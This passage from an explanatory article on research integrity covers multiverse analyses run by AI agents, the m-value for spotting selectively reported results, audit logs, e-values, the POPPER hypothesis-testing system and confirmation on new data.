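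Miao and colleagues drew a much larger curve from the logs of their AI agents. They pooled all of the roughly 6,000 specifications from neutral agents and agents that held beliefs about immigration, then kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. The estimated effect of immigration on support for welfare was negative in 71% of them. This is not the probability that the true effect is negative, because near-copies of one analysis count many times and the agents could all share a mistake. The curve is more useful for finding which choices matter. Given only descriptions of two analyses, one drawn at random from those with positive estimates and one from those with negative estimates, a statistical model could tell which was which 92% of the time.

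Thomas and colleagues object that whoever decides which specifications to include can still choose a favourable set. Vaccaro's answer is to preregister the multiverse itself, with a list of specifications and a rule for combining their results.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often other data would give a result as extreme. The m-value keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis. For a reported result t,

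m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share with a result ≥ t)

If the reported analysis is a random draw from the same pool, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A small value means the result lies in one of the tails.

Calculating it requires a pool of analyses, which the researchers' method, Agentic Bootstrap, produces with AI agents. A language model writes short descriptions of analysts with opposing beliefs and of one analyst with no belief either way. Several agents play each role and log every specification they fit, and a separate AI reviewer removes specifications with serious errors. The pool for the immigration question cost about $100, and researchers can use it to judge any number of published results on that question.

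One human team with anti-immigration views reported a Z statistic of −12.2, an extremely significant negative effect. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a Z that low or lower, so its m-value is 0.03. The middle 95% of the agents' Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could yield a strong negative effect or a significant positive one.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams and found that 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the pool. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human analyses and 16.7% among the agents' significant ones. They interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

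Other explanations are possible. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. An automatic revision also corrected faulty standard errors in the agents' analyses, while the human figures stayed as reported. Thousands of survey answers from one country in one year provide little independent evidence about immigration, and an analysis that treats them as independent will exaggerate its Z statistic. Some human results may therefore be extreme because of poor standard errors rather than a search for striking ones. The human teams also had less reason to search than most authors, because co-authorship did not depend on their results.

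The m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider reasonable. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the pool with a different company's agent, the two versions agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. This suggests that the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice of agent, although different agents may have learned the same habits from the same textbooks. The choice of beliefs also matters, because agents with more extreme beliefs would probably produce a wider range of results, making a doubtful result look more ordinary.

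An unusual analysis may also be the best one. In Domke's rain problem, the program that received most of the weight gave a higher chance of rain than most others, so its forecast might well get a small m-value. If nearly every analyst leaves out the same important variable, their analyses will get large m-values despite the shared mistake. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why an analysis differs from the rest, but not a reason to reject it.

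The m-value also provides little information about a score that the system itself has maximised, because the best of 1,000 scores is in the top thousandth by definition. The m-value is more useful when applied to the winning model's results, such as its forecast or its estimate of an effect's size.

### Complete logs

Specification curves and m-values both need a record of what the analyst tried. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested did better with logs and code than with the finished paper alone, and its accuracy on selective reporting rose from 53.5% to 70%. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research by AI systems. Vaccaro wants journals to ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why. Vaccaro also suggests that funders consider making preregistration a condition of funding.

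Storing a log is easy, but someone has to read it, and an auditor with 70% accuracy would still make many false accusations. Researchers can also withhold runs, so a log is more convincing if a system outside their control creates it and records when each run began.

*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for brain-imaging research that keeps records of this kind. The paper distinguishes between a plan sealed before the run, a mixture of exploration and later commitments, and an audit of a finished analysis. It also states for each case whether the platform ran the analysis or only reviewed it. These distinctions matter because a tidy record made afterwards can look just like a commitment made in advance. So far, the full protocol with a sealed plan has been demonstrated only on a public example, and AI agents carried out all the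 reported research analyses outside that protocol.

### Evidence that survives repeated looks

A plan or log is harder to use when the analyst doesn't know in advance how many tests to run. With e-values, an analyst can add evidence test by test and stop at any time. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most one if the null hypothesis is true.

Statistical evidence can be understood as the result of a bet. A gambler who doubts that a coin is fair starts with $1 and bets on each flip at even odds. Money on the correct side doubles, and the rest is lost. If the coin is fair, no strategy makes money on average, so ending with far more than $1 is evidence that the coin is unfair.

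Suppose the gambler follows the coin model with unknown bias and divides the money in proportion to its predictions. For the record 1, 1, 0:

| Flip | Share of the money on the side that came up | Money afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | $1.33 |
| 0 | 1/4 | $0.67 |

The final sum is the Bayes factor for this model against the fair coin, which is 1/12 divided by 1/8. Eight heads in a row would have turned the dollar into $28. Because the gambler's money equals a Bayes factor, the same limit on false alarms applies. If the coin is fair, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The gambler can also carry the winnings into a new game, so e-values from successive experiments multiply. E-values of 4 and 5, for example, combine to give 20, even if the first result determined which experiment came next.

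The guarantee requires the gambler to bet before seeing the flip. A program with 1, 1, 0 typed into it turns $1 into $8 on that record, but this is evidence only if someone wrote the program before the flips. The program must also be a proper probability model, meaning that its probabilities for all possible records sum to 1. If the coin is fair, the ratio of the program's reported probability to the fair coin's probability is, on average, exactly that sum, called the program's total mass. A program with a total mass of 10,000 therefore in effect starts the game with $10,000 instead of $1.

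E-values also offer a simple correction for a large search. If a system writes 1,000 programs before anyone sees the data, the average of their e-values is itself an e-value. The largest e-value divided by 1,000 cannot exceed that average, so it is safe to report. This correction subtracts 6.9 nats from the log of the largest e-value and is valid however similar the programs are. It does not cover programs that the system revises after seeing their scores on the same data.

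### POPPER

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, use e-values to let AI agents test hypotheses stated in plain English. Their system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by trying to refute its theories. One agent designs a test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the available variables. A language model then checks that the test is relevant to the hypothesis. A second agent writes the code, runs it and reports a p-value, which POPPER converts to an e-value:

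e = 0.5 / √p

POPPER multiplies the e-values together. If the product reaches 10, a threshold meant to limit false positives to 10%, it declares the hypothesis supported. Otherwise it keeps testing until it reaches its maximum number of tests. One example hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, a molecule immune cells use as a signal.

| Test | P-value | E-value | Product so far |
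|---|---|---|---|
| Do the proteins physically interact? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is the gene's activity correlated with that of related genes? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Do variants that change its activity affect immune cells? | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare variants affect immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

The third test gave no p-value, and the published total implies that POPPER counted it as 0.5. The conversion is conservative, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less to reach 10. In return, the failed first test counts against the hypothesis instead of being left out.

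Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. They used a collection of hypotheses from six fields and two sets of hypotheses about genes.

| | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| The same, combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
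| The same, without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| True hypotheses accepted by POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

Fisher's method is a standard way of combining p-values from independent tests, but it does not account for stopping when the result looks good. On the interleukin-2 task, nine human specialists had error rates similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. The group was too small to rule out a real difference in error rates.

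The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions that POPPER can only approximate. If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no real effect for any of the tests to find. Three of the researchers rated a sample of 90 proposed tests and judged that only 77% met this condition strongly, while the AI checker passed 85%. Each p-value must also be valid given all the information the agents already have, so they must not choose a test because of patterns in the data it will use. Hiding the data from the agent that designs the tests helps, but several of the gene databases are public, and the language model may have been trained on text about their contents. The shuffled data cannot reveal this problem, because shuffling removes the patterns the model might have learned.

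The second agent also has to do the statistics correctly, because e-values cannot correct a wrong p-value. The main results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

The 10% limit applies to each hypothesis separately. If an AI system generates 1,000 false hypotheses and sends them all to POPPER, about 100 could pass. Huang and colleagues don't control the share of accepted hypotheses that are false, and they leave that problem to future work.

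### A final test on new data

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the winning model and test it on data collected afterwards. The number of models the system tried then doesn't matter, even if nobody logged it, because the search could not have adapted to data that did not yet exist. The test detects a program that copied the old data, but not one with a bonus term.

The main difficulty is collecting enough data. Suppose a search settles on a model in which a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the model is correct. Each new flip then adds an average of 0.057 nats of evidence against a fair coin, so it takes about 53 flips to turn $1 into $20. If the correct model is only slightly better than its rival, as when the coin lands heads 55% of the time, it takes about 600. Patients and field seasons are much harder to add than coin flips, and nobody can rerun a past election.

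A model's failure on new data can also be hard to interpret, because the world may have changed or the new sample may differ from the old one. In the ImageNet study by Recht and colleagues, for example, the new images were slightly harder. Comparing the selected model with a simple one on the same new data helps, since a harder sample usually makes both perform worse.

Repeated testing makes new data a less reliable check, as it does with any held-out set, and with small datasets the reusable holdout and the Ladder allow little more than a few tests. Vaccaro recommends preregistering the follow-up study, which fixes the model and the criterion for success before any new data are collected. If the study uses e-values, the researchers can keep collecting data when the first batch is inconclusive, provided they don't change the model or they test each revision only on observations they had not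 seen when they made it.
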